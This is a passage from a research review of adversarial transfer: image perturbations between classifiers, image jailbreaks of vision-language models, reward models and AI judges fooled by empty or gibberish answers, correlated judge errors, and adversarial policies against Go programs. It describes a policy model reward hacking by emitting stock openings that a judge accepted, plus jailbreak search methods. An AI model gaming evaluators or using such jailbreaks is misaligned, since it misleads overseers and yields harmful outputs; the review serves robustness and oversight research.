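A direct attack on the trained ResNet-50 succeeded on 32.2% of images, so the trained network still had many weaknesses. The ordinary network was of little help in finding them, even though it had the same architecture.

### Slightly robust source models

An adversarially trained network can be more useful than an ordinary one for finding other networks' weaknesses. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test images from one network's internal features, as Ilyas and colleagues had done with training images, and tested an ordinary network on them. It correctly classified 58.3% of the images rebuilt from another ordinary network's features, and 79.9% when the features came from a network trained against perturbations with an l2 length of 1/16. When the training perturbations had a length of 1, accuracy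 fell to 56.3%.

They conclude that slightly robust networks learn features that more networks share. But the low figure for the ordinary network may have another cause. Its features change so easily that each rebuilt image stays close to the unrelated picture it started from, and what remains of that picture could mislead the classifier.

Their attack experiments avoid this problem. Perturbations built on slightly robust networks were a little better than those built on ordinary networks at causing errors of any kind in other networks. They were far better at making other networks output a chosen label, which the ordinary ones rarely did.

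Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, repeated the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. They always used a ResNet-50 as the source network. The table shows how often other networks gave the chosen label for each l2 length of the perturbations used to train the source.

| Target | Ordinary source | Trained at length 0.1 | Trained at length 1 |
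|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| Vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Training at a length of 0.1 more than quadrupled the success rate on ResNet-50 v2, even though the attack's budget allows a length of about 24.

Springer and colleagues suggest that more robust networks use fewer of the fragile patterns in images. A slightly robust source still uses patterns that many networks share, but a very robust one doesn't use many of the patterns that ordinary networks rely on, so attacks computed on it don't disturb those patterns. This fits the decline between training lengths of 0.1 and 1 for the convolutional targets, but the best length was higher for CLIP and the vision transformer.

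Target models adversarially trained with perturbations of length 3 resisted targeted attacks from ordinary source models, but the success rate rose substantially as the source model became more robust.

### Weaknesses that robust models share

If robust networks rely on similar features, they may also fail on the same perturbations. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet and compared them with ordinary versions. The transfer tests used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, with both versions of each. The attack was designed to transfer and had a perturbation budget of 16 out of 255.

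| Source | Accuracy of ordinary targets | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

These are averages over all the perturbed images, so a lower figure means stronger transfer. The robust sources had an advantage of about six percentage points against ordinary targets and 35 points against robust targets.

Comparisons between the columns are less reliable. The accuracy figures include images that a network misclassified before the attack, and the 36 adversarially trained networks classified only 50% to 72% of ordinary images correctly. They were also trained with a budget of 2. A direct attack with a budget of 5 reduced all of them to less than 13% accuracy, so their training offered little protection at 16. The 13.2% accuracy shows that perturbations from robust sources are effective against these networks,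 but it doesn't show that adversarial training made them more fragile than ordinary networks.

Awad and colleagues attribute the sharing to features that correspond to parts of the object. In one example, the pixels that mattered most to a robust DenseNet were on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and background. This explanation is plausible, but a few images aren't enough to establish it.

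*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* uses a stricter test, which limits changes to 4 out of 255 and counts only images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack. Plain many-step attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary networks on an average of 2.8% of images. Among four adversarially trained networks of different designs, the average was 5.8%.

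Both transfer rates are low, but robust networks are also harder to attack directly. Direct attacks fooled the four robust networks on an average of 30% of images, so a transferred attack was about a fifth as successful as a direct one. On the ordinary ResNet-50, the direct attack always worked, but only about one in 35 of its successes carried over to a typical target. Relative to direct attacks, transferred attacks were therefore much more successful among the robust networks.

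The same pattern appeared in models that answer questions about images. The experimenters kept one language model and swapped its image encoder. Attacks built with the ordinary CLIP encoder fooled systems with robust encoders on at most 0.6% of questions. Attacks built with one robust encoder fooled systems with another on 6% to 12%, close to the 13% to 14% for direct attacks. This is a lenient test of transfer between robust models, because the robust encoders are all adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP with the same architecture. But the shared architecture alone does not explain the transfer, since ordinary CLIP has it too.

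### Why older studies found stronger transfer

The 2.8% transfer rate between ordinary networks is well below the high rates in earlier work, but the results may not conflict, because the experiments used different budgets and counted different things.

| Experiment | Budget (out of 255) | Images counted | Result between ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, universal | 10 | All | 39% to 74% changed label |
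| Kurakin and colleagues, many steps | 16 | Those the source got wrong | 30% to 46% also wrong on the target |
| Awad and colleagues, designed to transfer | 16 | All | 67% wrong |
| *Shared Vulnerabilities*, plain attack | 16 | Those all models first got right | 6.2% wrong |
| *Shared Vulnerabilities*, plain attack | 4 | Those all models first got right | 2.8% wrong |

The last two rows show that the budget explains only part of the difference, since the plain attack reached just 6.2% even at a budget of 16. Transforming the input during the search raised that rate to 71.9% with the same source and targets. At a budget of 4, the attack with transformations reached 14.3%.

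Measured transfer rates also depend on the choice of images. Kurakin and colleagues' rates included photographs that the networks misclassified even without a perturbation. The stricter test excludes these photographs, but it probably also over-represents easy images that lie far from every model's decision boundary, so it may understate transfer on typical photographs.

The older networks were also more alike. Kurakin and colleagues tested four versions of Inception, whereas the 2026 study tested perturbations from a ResNet on a newer convolutional network and two transformers. Awad and colleagues found that perturbations could transfer strongly even between ordinary networks if they belonged to the same family, for example from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201. *TransferBench*, a benchmark for attacks that use several source models, criticizes earlier tests for neglecting the choice of sources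 and leaving out robust targets.

How the source network was trained can matter more than any of this. At a budget of 16, a plain attack on an adversarially trained Swin transformer fooled four ordinary networks on 78.5% of images, compared with 6.2% when the source was the ordinary ResNet-50. The researchers warn that high rates at this budget may reflect damage to the image's content. Both perturbations had the same size limit, so size alone can't explain the gap, but the robust model's perturbation may have changed more of what the picture shows. When Shafahi and colleagues attacked their universally trained network with a large budget, the perturbed images similarly took on recognizable features of another class. Showing the perturbed images to people would help separate errors that models share from reasonable responses to an altered picture.

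### Training against public models

If perturbations from different source models have a lot in common, a defender could train against a few sources and be protected from many. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *PUBDEF*. Their defence, PubDef, is meant to protect a model with secret weights from an attacker who uses publicly available models and can't train a new one.

Each PubDef model was trained on plain many-step attacks from three or four public models. For CIFAR-10, these source models were one ordinary network, two trained against adversarial perturbations under different norms, and one trained to withstand corruptions such as noise. Each PubDef model was then tested against 264 attacks, covering every combination of 24 public models and 11 search methods. The reported accuracy is the model's accuracy under the most successful attack.

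| Images | PubDef, no attack | PubDef, worst transfer attack | Best adversarially trained model, worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 88.6% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.2% | 50.8% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet | 78.6% | 63.0% | 36.2% |

The paper also gives the ImageNet accuracy under attack as 62.3%. The worst attack reduced the accuracy of undefended models to zero. Without an attack, PubDef's accuracy was within about five percentage points of the undefended models', whereas adversarial training lowered accuracy by 11 to 17 points.

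On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack left out of training reduced accuracy by only 1.7 points more than the strongest attack included. Training against attacks from all 24 public models instead of four improved accuracy under attack by about one point. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferable perturbations have a low-dimensional structure, which would explain why so few source models are enough.

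The source models still have to be varied. Accuracy under the worst attack fell from 88.6% to 56.9% without the corruption-trained source, and to 60.1% without the one trained against l2 perturbations. Leaving out the ordinary source reduced it only to 83.4%. The cosine similarity between perturbations was about 0.23 within each of the two adversarially trained groups, and lower within the other groups and between groups. The perturbations therefore probably form a handful of overlapping families of directions, with the tightest among robust models.

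A direct attack with enough steps still reduced PubDef's accuracy to zero. An attack that used no gradients, only 1,000 queries to the model, reduced the CIFAR-10 version's accuracy to 8.8%, so unhelpful gradients elsewhere don't fully explain this result. PubDef remains easy to fool in directions that attacks on the public models don't find. Testing perturbations built on one PubDef model against another, trained separately, would show whether those directions are specific to one trained model or common to all models trained this way.

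## Experiments in which perturbations fail to transfer

Transfer between image classifiers is often weak but seldom absent. But *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 40 vision-language models and found almost no transfer except between closely related models.

### Images optimized against vision-language models

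In most of the models in this study, a small network called the connector converts the vision encoder's output into vectors that the language model can take as input.

Schaeffer and colleagues searched for images that would make a model give harmful answers to harmful requests. Each image had to work with many requests, so "universal" here means across text prompts, not across photographs as in earlier sections. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, scored how harmful and how useful the answers were.

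The search succeeded on every model it attacked, usually within 500 steps. The resulting images had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared a vision encoder or a language model with the attacked one. Attacking eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one, but it didn't make the images transfer. Each of three images made this way worked on all eight models in its group and on none outside it.

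The researchers then tried pairs of models that were much more alike.

| Target model | Effect of an image built on the original model |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights, additional training data | Score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% |
| The same model after three passes through its training data instead of one | Score of about 40%, against about 30% without an attack |
| Same starting weights, but with the connector trained first | No transfer |

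On the attacked model itself, the score was about 87.5%. Transfer to later versions of one model weakened steadily as training continued.

Attacking several closely related models together worked much better. An image built to attack eight of them was nearly as effective on a ninth as on the original eight. The exception was again the model whose connector had been trained first, while the language model stayed fixed. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that the way image information enters the language model strongly affects transfer.

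### A proof about rotated representations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues propose an explanation that distinguishes changes to a network's input from changes to its representation, the internal values it computes from the input.

Suppose a network's score is

f(x) = w·φ(x),

where φ(x) is a representation with H values and w holds the weights on them. A second network has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Its score is w·QQ⁻¹φ(x), which equals w·φ(x), so the two networks give the same score for every input. Any change to the input therefore harms both equally.

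Adding a vector δ to the representation, however, changes the first network's score by w·δ and the second's by (Qᵀw)·δ, which equals w·(Qδ). The two changes generally differ.

For instance, suppose the first network has the representation (2, 5) and the weights (1, 0), which give a score of 2. Rotating both vectors by a quarter turn gives the second network's representation, (−5, 2), and weights, (0, 1), which also give a score of 2. Adding (−3, 0) to each network's representation lowers the first score to −1 and leaves the second at 2.

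To measure how much of an attack carries over, take the strongest change to the first network's representation within an l2 budget ε. It points along w and shifts the score by ε‖w‖. The same vector shifts the second network's score by ε w·(Qw)/‖w‖. The transfer ratio is the second shift divided by the first:

R = w·(Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. This assumes that Q is a rotation or reflection, which leaves lengths unchanged.

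If Q is chosen at random, Qw is equally likely to point in any direction, and R is one coordinate of a random unit vector. R is distributed symmetrically around 0, so its mean is 0. The squares of all H coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so R² averages 1/H. The standard deviation of R is therefore 1/√H.

For 512 dimensions, the width of a ResNet18's last internal layer, that is about 0.044. An attack that moves the first network's score by 100 would typically move the second's by about 4, and half the time it would move it in the direction the attacker doesn't want. In the linear example with 10,000 inputs, the corresponding ratio was 0.2. The paper's bound on the chance that R is at least t in either direction,

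2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2),

puts the chance of a ratio of 0.2 below one in 13,000. (The paper says that the harm itself falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. Its formulas show that the typical harm falls only as 1/√H, while the chance of exceeding a fixed ratio falls exponentially.)

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are not rotated copies of each other. Many couldn't be, because a ReLU acts on one coordinate at a time, so rotating the values before it would usually change the network's function. The proof shows that two networks can give the same output for every input and still respond differently to an internal change, but only experiments can show how closely trained networks resemble this case.

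### Ten networks with different random starts

Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. Each was about 95% accurate. Using 20 images from one class, they searched for a single perturbation that would make one, three, five or seven of the networks give a chosen wrong label. They added it either to the pixels or to the values at an inner layer, then tested it at the same place in the other networks.

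Perturbations of the pixels fooled new networks about as often as they fooled the source networks, or slightly less often. Perturbations of inner layers also fooled their source networks but had little or no effect on new ones. Those of the first layer did occasionally transfer, perhaps because the networks' representations have not yet diverged much there.

Larger perturbations of the inner layers damaged the source networks more but did not transfer better. Adding more source networks did not help either. The averaging formula for several sources also predicts no benefit if the cosine between any two networks' gradients is zero, because the average of the source gradients then has zero cosine with a new network's gradient too.

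The test of the pixel perturbations was easy because the budgets were large, from 0.25 to 1.0 per value. If the pixels are on a scale from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget is about eight times the 8/255 common on CIFAR-10, which could leave room for visible features of the target class. The failure to transfer at inner layers is more informative, because it occurred even when the perturbation reliably fooled its source networks.

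Pixel changes chosen for their effect on one classifier's inner features can transfer to another network. The target network computes its own representation of the altered image, so the two networks' internal coordinates needn't match. In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019), such changes transferred better than competition-winning attacks, by over 30% on measures that require the attack to produce a specific label.

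Gupta and colleagues found that vectors inserted directly among a language model's internal inputs mostly failed to transfer between independently trained models, but did transfer between fine-tuned versions of the same model.

### Applying the explanation to images

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on a vision-language model like a change to the model's representation, because the connector converts the image before it reaches the language model. Text, by contrast, arrives in a form that many models share. A revised version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, makes this difference central to its explanation.

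The proof doesn't fully support the analogy. An image is an input to the complete system, so by the proof, every image attack would transfer perfectly between two vision-language models that computed the same function of image and text. The null result therefore means that the models compute different functions, at least on images optimized for an attack. Different connectors could cause this difference, but the proof doesn't show that they do.

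The paper's measurements provide some independent evidence for the connector's role. After the connector, no two of the models compared had closely aligned representations of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. For some groups of models, however, centred kernel alignment was high there. This measure ignores rotations, so the result resembles the situation in the proof. When Gupta and colleagues optimized a perturbation after the connector, using only the language model, it did transfer to other models.

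Optimized text also transferred among 16 vision-language models from the suite that Schaeffer and colleagues used, although the success rate of a single attack on new models ranged from 0 to 100%. General resistance to transferred attacks therefore doesn't explain why the images failed to transfer.

Other image attacks on vision-language models do transfer. X-Transfer's universal perturbations, built on CLIP-style encoders, degraded the captions of several vision-language models. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built universal perturbations on a group of open encoders, with a budget of 16/255. Each was meant to make a model describe any photograph as if it were a chosen target image. On photographs not used to build the perturbations, the success rate was 61.7% for GPT-4o, 56.7% for Gemini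 2.0 and 15.9% for Claude.

The criterion for success was lenient: the similarity between a model's descriptions of the perturbed photograph and of the target had to exceed 0.3. GPT-4o's description matched all three of the target's keywords only 9.9% of the time. But perturbations built for individual images succeeded on at most 6.1% of new photographs with GPT-4o, so the universal search had found perturbations that transfer to new photographs better than most do.

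These successes are consistent with the explanation if the two kinds of attack depend on the connector in different ways. Each connector learns to translate the encoder's response to a cat into vectors that its own language model treats as a cat. A perturbation that makes the encoder respond as if to a cat should then work in every system built on that encoder, however different the connectors are. An image that makes a language model answer a request it would normally refuse may instead depend on unusual vectors, which the connectors were not trained to translate consistently. Running both kinds of search on the same pairs of models would test this conjecture.

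The conjecture does predict that attacks on what a model sees should transfer between models with similar encoders, and several experiments fit this prediction. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) built systems with different encoders and the same language model. Attacks on captions and answers transferred well among systems with CLIP-based encoders, and between two systems with large, adversarially trained encoders of one family. They transferred little between the two groups, despite the shared language model. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) also reports that attacks meant to produce a chosen output transfer better between models with similar encoders, such as BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, with very uneven results between other models.

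Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) conclude in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that perturbations do their harm mainly through the encoder's features, even when the language model's gradients are also used to find them. Strong random changes to the image before it reached the encoder restored much of the performance of ordinary models. The attacker didn't know about the random changes, so the test doesn't show how well this defense would withstand an attack designed around it.

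Perturbations built on some encoders transfer poorly. In *VEAttack* (2025), perturbations built on the encoders of Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2 had difficulty affecting other models' captions at a budget of 16 out of 255. The paper suggests that these encoders' features have moved too far from those of standard models such as CLIP. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) notes that two encoders can rely on different parts of the same photograph, and that an encoder alone can rely on different parts from those the full system uses to write an answer. A perturbation may then alter regions that the target makes little use of.

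### What failed searches can establish

Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly leave open whether transferable attacks on vision-language models exist. Their study has two controls that many null results lack. The search always worked on its source models, and the scoring detected strong transfer between closely related models. A broken search or an insensitive measure therefore can't explain the overall result. However, scores varied by about ten percentage points even without an attack, which is enough to hide a small effect.

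The researchers attacked 30 models individually, so transferable images were probably rare among the results of this search. If one search in ten produced a transferable image, 30 independent searches would all fail only about 4% of the time. But all the attempts used the same basic method, and the calculation doesn't apply to other methods.

Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that their perturbations failed to transfer because the search had too many images to choose from. A 512 by 512 colour image can take about 10^1,900,000 forms, whereas an earlier text attack chose among at most about 10^104 strings. The search could therefore find an image that worked on eight models but not on a ninth. This would explain why attacking eight took no longer than attacking one. It can't be the whole explanation, because perturbations of ordinary photographs also have many adjustable numbers, about 150,000,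 and many of these perturbations transfer between classifiers.

If the conjecture is right, a more constrained search might succeed where this one failed. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li et al., 2026) reports at least partial success with such a search, in which an image built on a single source model raised the average success rate on four other open models from about 25% with text alone to 58%.

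The new study shows that such attacks can transfer from a single source, but it used different models, so it doesn't show that the original images or models would now give another result. Similarly, in experiments on classifiers, UnivIntruder rarely succeeded on ResNets without random changes to the image during its search, so someone who tried only that version might have reported a null result.

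Claims of successful transfer also need careful checking. An earlier paper by Niu and colleagues reported transferable images and gave an example of a harmful answer from LLaVA, one of the target models. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent LLaVA the same request without an image, it gave nearly the same answer. This suggests that LLaVA complied easily and that the image may have contributed nothing.

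The contrast between image and text attacks is also less sharp than the 2024 result suggested. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) found that optimized text transferred poorly and inconsistently among 13 open models. The paper's 2024 preprint was titled *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, where "universal" refers to transfer between models. A theory of why text attacks transfer and image attacks don't must also explain why some text attacks fail to transfer.

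Proving that a particular attack cannot transfer requires knowing what the target model computes. This was possible for the marked digits of Tramèr and colleagues, where the linear model ignored the feature that the quadratic model used. For large models, it is more practical to change the suspected cause of transfer and measure the effect. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* did this in a study of 20 open language models and 33 attacks. Models with more similar representations of harmless prompts shared more vulnerabilities, and using only harmless training material to make two models more alike increased transfer between them.

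## Evidence from reward models, AI judges and Go programs

Reward models, AI judges and the value networks of Go programs are learned evaluators, trained models whose outputs other systems use as scores. Their errors can cause problems even without an attacker, because training a system to score higher can teach it to exploit those errors.

### From an input to a score

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person preferred. The standard formula converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers response y₂ to response y₁:

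P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))),

where x is the prompt and r is the score. A lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible.

The simplest search, best-of-n, has a language model write n responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its responses score higher on average, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Because this training averages over many prompts, it favours reward model errors that recur across them, much as universal attacks favour weaknesses that images share.

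An AI judge is a language model instructed to grade responses. In one common arrangement, it is given a question, a response and a reference answer, and outputs "yes" if the response matches the reference or "no" if it doesn't. The model in training receives a reward of 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no".

A Go program's value network estimates the chance of winning from a board position. The program searches possible continuations and chooses moves that lead to high estimates. If an opponent can steer the game towards positions where the estimates are badly wrong, the search will lead the program into them.

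### Empty answers that many judges accept

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that they noticed a weakness in their AI judge, Qwen2.5-72B, when a training run collapsed. The language model being trained had stopped solving problems and wrote only stock openings such as "Solution", which the judge accepted as correct.

They then tested a range of judges with ten responses that had no content: a blank space, three punctuation marks, and six stock openings in four languages. The questions came from five reasoning benchmarks, three of them mathematical. Every acceptance was a mistake, so the false positive rate is the share of these responses that a judge accepted.

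| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with empty answers added to its training | 0.1% | 2.9% |

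The weakness recurs across questions and across judges from different companies, but its strength varies widely, and the kind of problem that produces the most errors depends on the judge. GPT-4o accepted 21.5% of the empty answers on school arithmetic problems and 3.6% on competition mathematics, while Claude 4 accepted 4.7% and 28.2% respectively.

Removing the question from the judge's instructions reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average rate on the arithmetic problems from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps the judge had been solving the question, finding that the reference answer was right, and saying "yes" without checking the response. That can't be the full explanation, because the same change reduced the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a benchmark of general reasoning questions.

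Asking one judge for written reasoning and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably protect it. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Retraining worked much better. Ordinary training on 160,000 graded responses had already reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate to 1.1%, even though the grades came from Qwen2.5-72B, one of the most easily fooled judges. Zhao and colleagues then added 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, all labelled as wrong, and the rate fell to 0.1%. The added examples included none of the ten test responses, and the judge's agreement with human graders barely changed. But the rate was measured only on those ten fixed responses, so a new search against the retrained judge might still find others that fool it.

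### Different faults in three reward models

A search designed to find disagreements between reward models produced much less uniform results. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. As long as the target model's score R₁ stays above that of an ordinary response, the reward is

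R₁ − λR₂,

where R₂ is the second model's score and λ is a weight between 8 and 12. With λ = 10, a response with scores of +1 and −2 earns 21, while one that both models score at +3 earns −27.

They applied the search to three of the leading reward models of the time and found a different fault in each.

| Reward model | Responses that scored too highly | Success rate according to people |
|---|---|---|
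| Skywork-Gemma 27B | Repetitions of the prompt | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Long text with gibberish in the middle | 83% |
| Nemotron 340B | Text without punctuation | 79% |

An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the adversarial response higher than the ordinary one but the human annotators preferred the ordinary one. Each fault was systematic in the sense that it could be exploited on many prompts. Bukharin and colleagues report weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models.

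The search method partly explains this result. For the attacks on Skywork and Nemotron 340B, the search selected responses that a second model, Llama-Nemotron 70B, scored low. Nakkiran's image attacks avoided transfer in a similar way. The failure to transfer from Llama-Nemotron 70B to Nemotron 340B is more informative, because the search for those attacks used an unnamed in-house model as the second model.

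The researchers also used AI judges to decide which attacks had succeeded. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B, while DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% and people confirmed 83%. Llama 405B confirmed 99% and 82% of the attacks on the other two reward models. It may have missed the faults in the Llama-Nemotron attacks because it shares a weakness with that model, which belongs to the same family.

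Even nearly identical evaluators can make different errors. In a synthetic test, two reward models started from the same weights and trained on the same preference data, but in a different order. The search still raised one model's score while lowering the other's. On all 128 test prompts, it produced a response that the target model scored above average but that a larger model, used as the ground truth, scored about two standard deviations below average or worse. Ordinary reinforcement learning, continued well past its best point, did so on only 1.3% of prompts.

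To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these bad responses to its training data, each paired with a better response, and trained a new model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Reinforcement learning could then continue for two to three times as many steps before the quality of the responses declined. Adding more examples made the results worse, probably because the examples were too similar. The researchers acknowledge that their search can miss an error that both reward models share, so the repaired model may still have such errors.

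### What ensembles remove and what they leave

An older experiment measured how much of the error depends on random choices in training. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The pretraining seed determined each model's starting weights and sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

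The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary data. On summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. A model's top-scoring responses also lost more of their score when rescored by a model with a different pretraining seed than by one that differed only in its fine-tuning seed.

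This suggests averaging the scores of several reward models. If one of five models overrates a response by 5 points and the other four score it correctly, the average is only 1 point too high. If all five overrate it by 5 points, the average is also 5 points too high.

For summaries, best-of-n search with a single reward model beat the original language model on 85.3% of prompts. An ensemble of five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble of five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. The larger reward model that judged these summaries was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. PaLM 2, a separate language model, also rated the ensembles higher, but its ratings showed more decline in quality during reinforcement learning.

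All the reward models in the ensemble shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries from a model trained for quality doubled in length, and those from a model trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

People had slightly preferred longer summaries, so reinforcement learning seems to have amplified a weak pattern in the data. The lists are harder to explain, because they were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers.

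Developers have since looked for ensembles that need fewer computing resources. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes one that attaches several scoring heads to a single shared network. Its members have the same pretraining, so, judging by the 2023 results, they should share more of their errors than separately pretrained models do.

### Correlated errors between language models

If language models often make the same mistakes, a second AI judge is a weak check on the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have given 33%. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

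Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but the differences between pairs of models are still informative. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Mistakes in the answer key could partly explain the effect of accuracy, because accurate models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong together.

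Kim and colleagues also found that a judge without the answer key overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts the mistakes that it shares with them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this kind of favouritism with a similarity score,

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

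Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, their expected agreement is 65.3%, so if they actually agree on 79%, κ is 0.39. The published version uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer instead of their final choices.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. The researchers also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

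Later studies express the overlap as an effective number of votes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, this number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the panel had only 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Attacks built on several source models have a similar limit.

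All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to an independent panel. Part of the overlap in errors comes from items on which people also disagree, but Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the gap, and human annotators had 5.79 effective votes on the same measure.

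*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for a panel of 21 judge configurations, which was worth about 2.6 independent votes. The error correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so using different families helped only partly. The panel still outperformed each of its members.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges built from older open models with judges built from three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). Ten judges built from five open models had an error correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent votes. The three leading judges were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were worth only 1.4 independent votes.

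The errors of leading judges and open judges had a correlation of 0.07. A panel of 11 judges of both kinds had 3.8 effective votes, but its majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges alone. Adding weak judges can therefore make a panel's errors more independent but its verdicts less accurate.

These correlations describe mistakes on ordinary inputs, whereas a search produces unusual ones. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on but still shared some errors. A second judge may therefore miss some of what a search finds even when the benchmark correlation is low, and catch some of it even when the correlation is high.

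### A blind spot in Go programs

Go provides a clearer test, because the rules determine who has won. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an adversary on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights.

The first search found an adversary that caused KataGo to pass too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. After the researchers added a rule that prevented the early pass, the adversary lost all 1,000 games in a new test.

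A second search, against the patched program, found a more serious weakness. The adversary induces KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

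Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Even these few wins against other strong programs are evidence of a shared weakness, because the adversary is a poor player that loses to human amateurs.

These rates probably understate how much the programs share the same weakness. The adversary predicts its opponent's replies using KataGo's network, so it is partly overfitted to KataGo. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert also beat Leela Zero, and other people have used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

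### Retraining the Go programs

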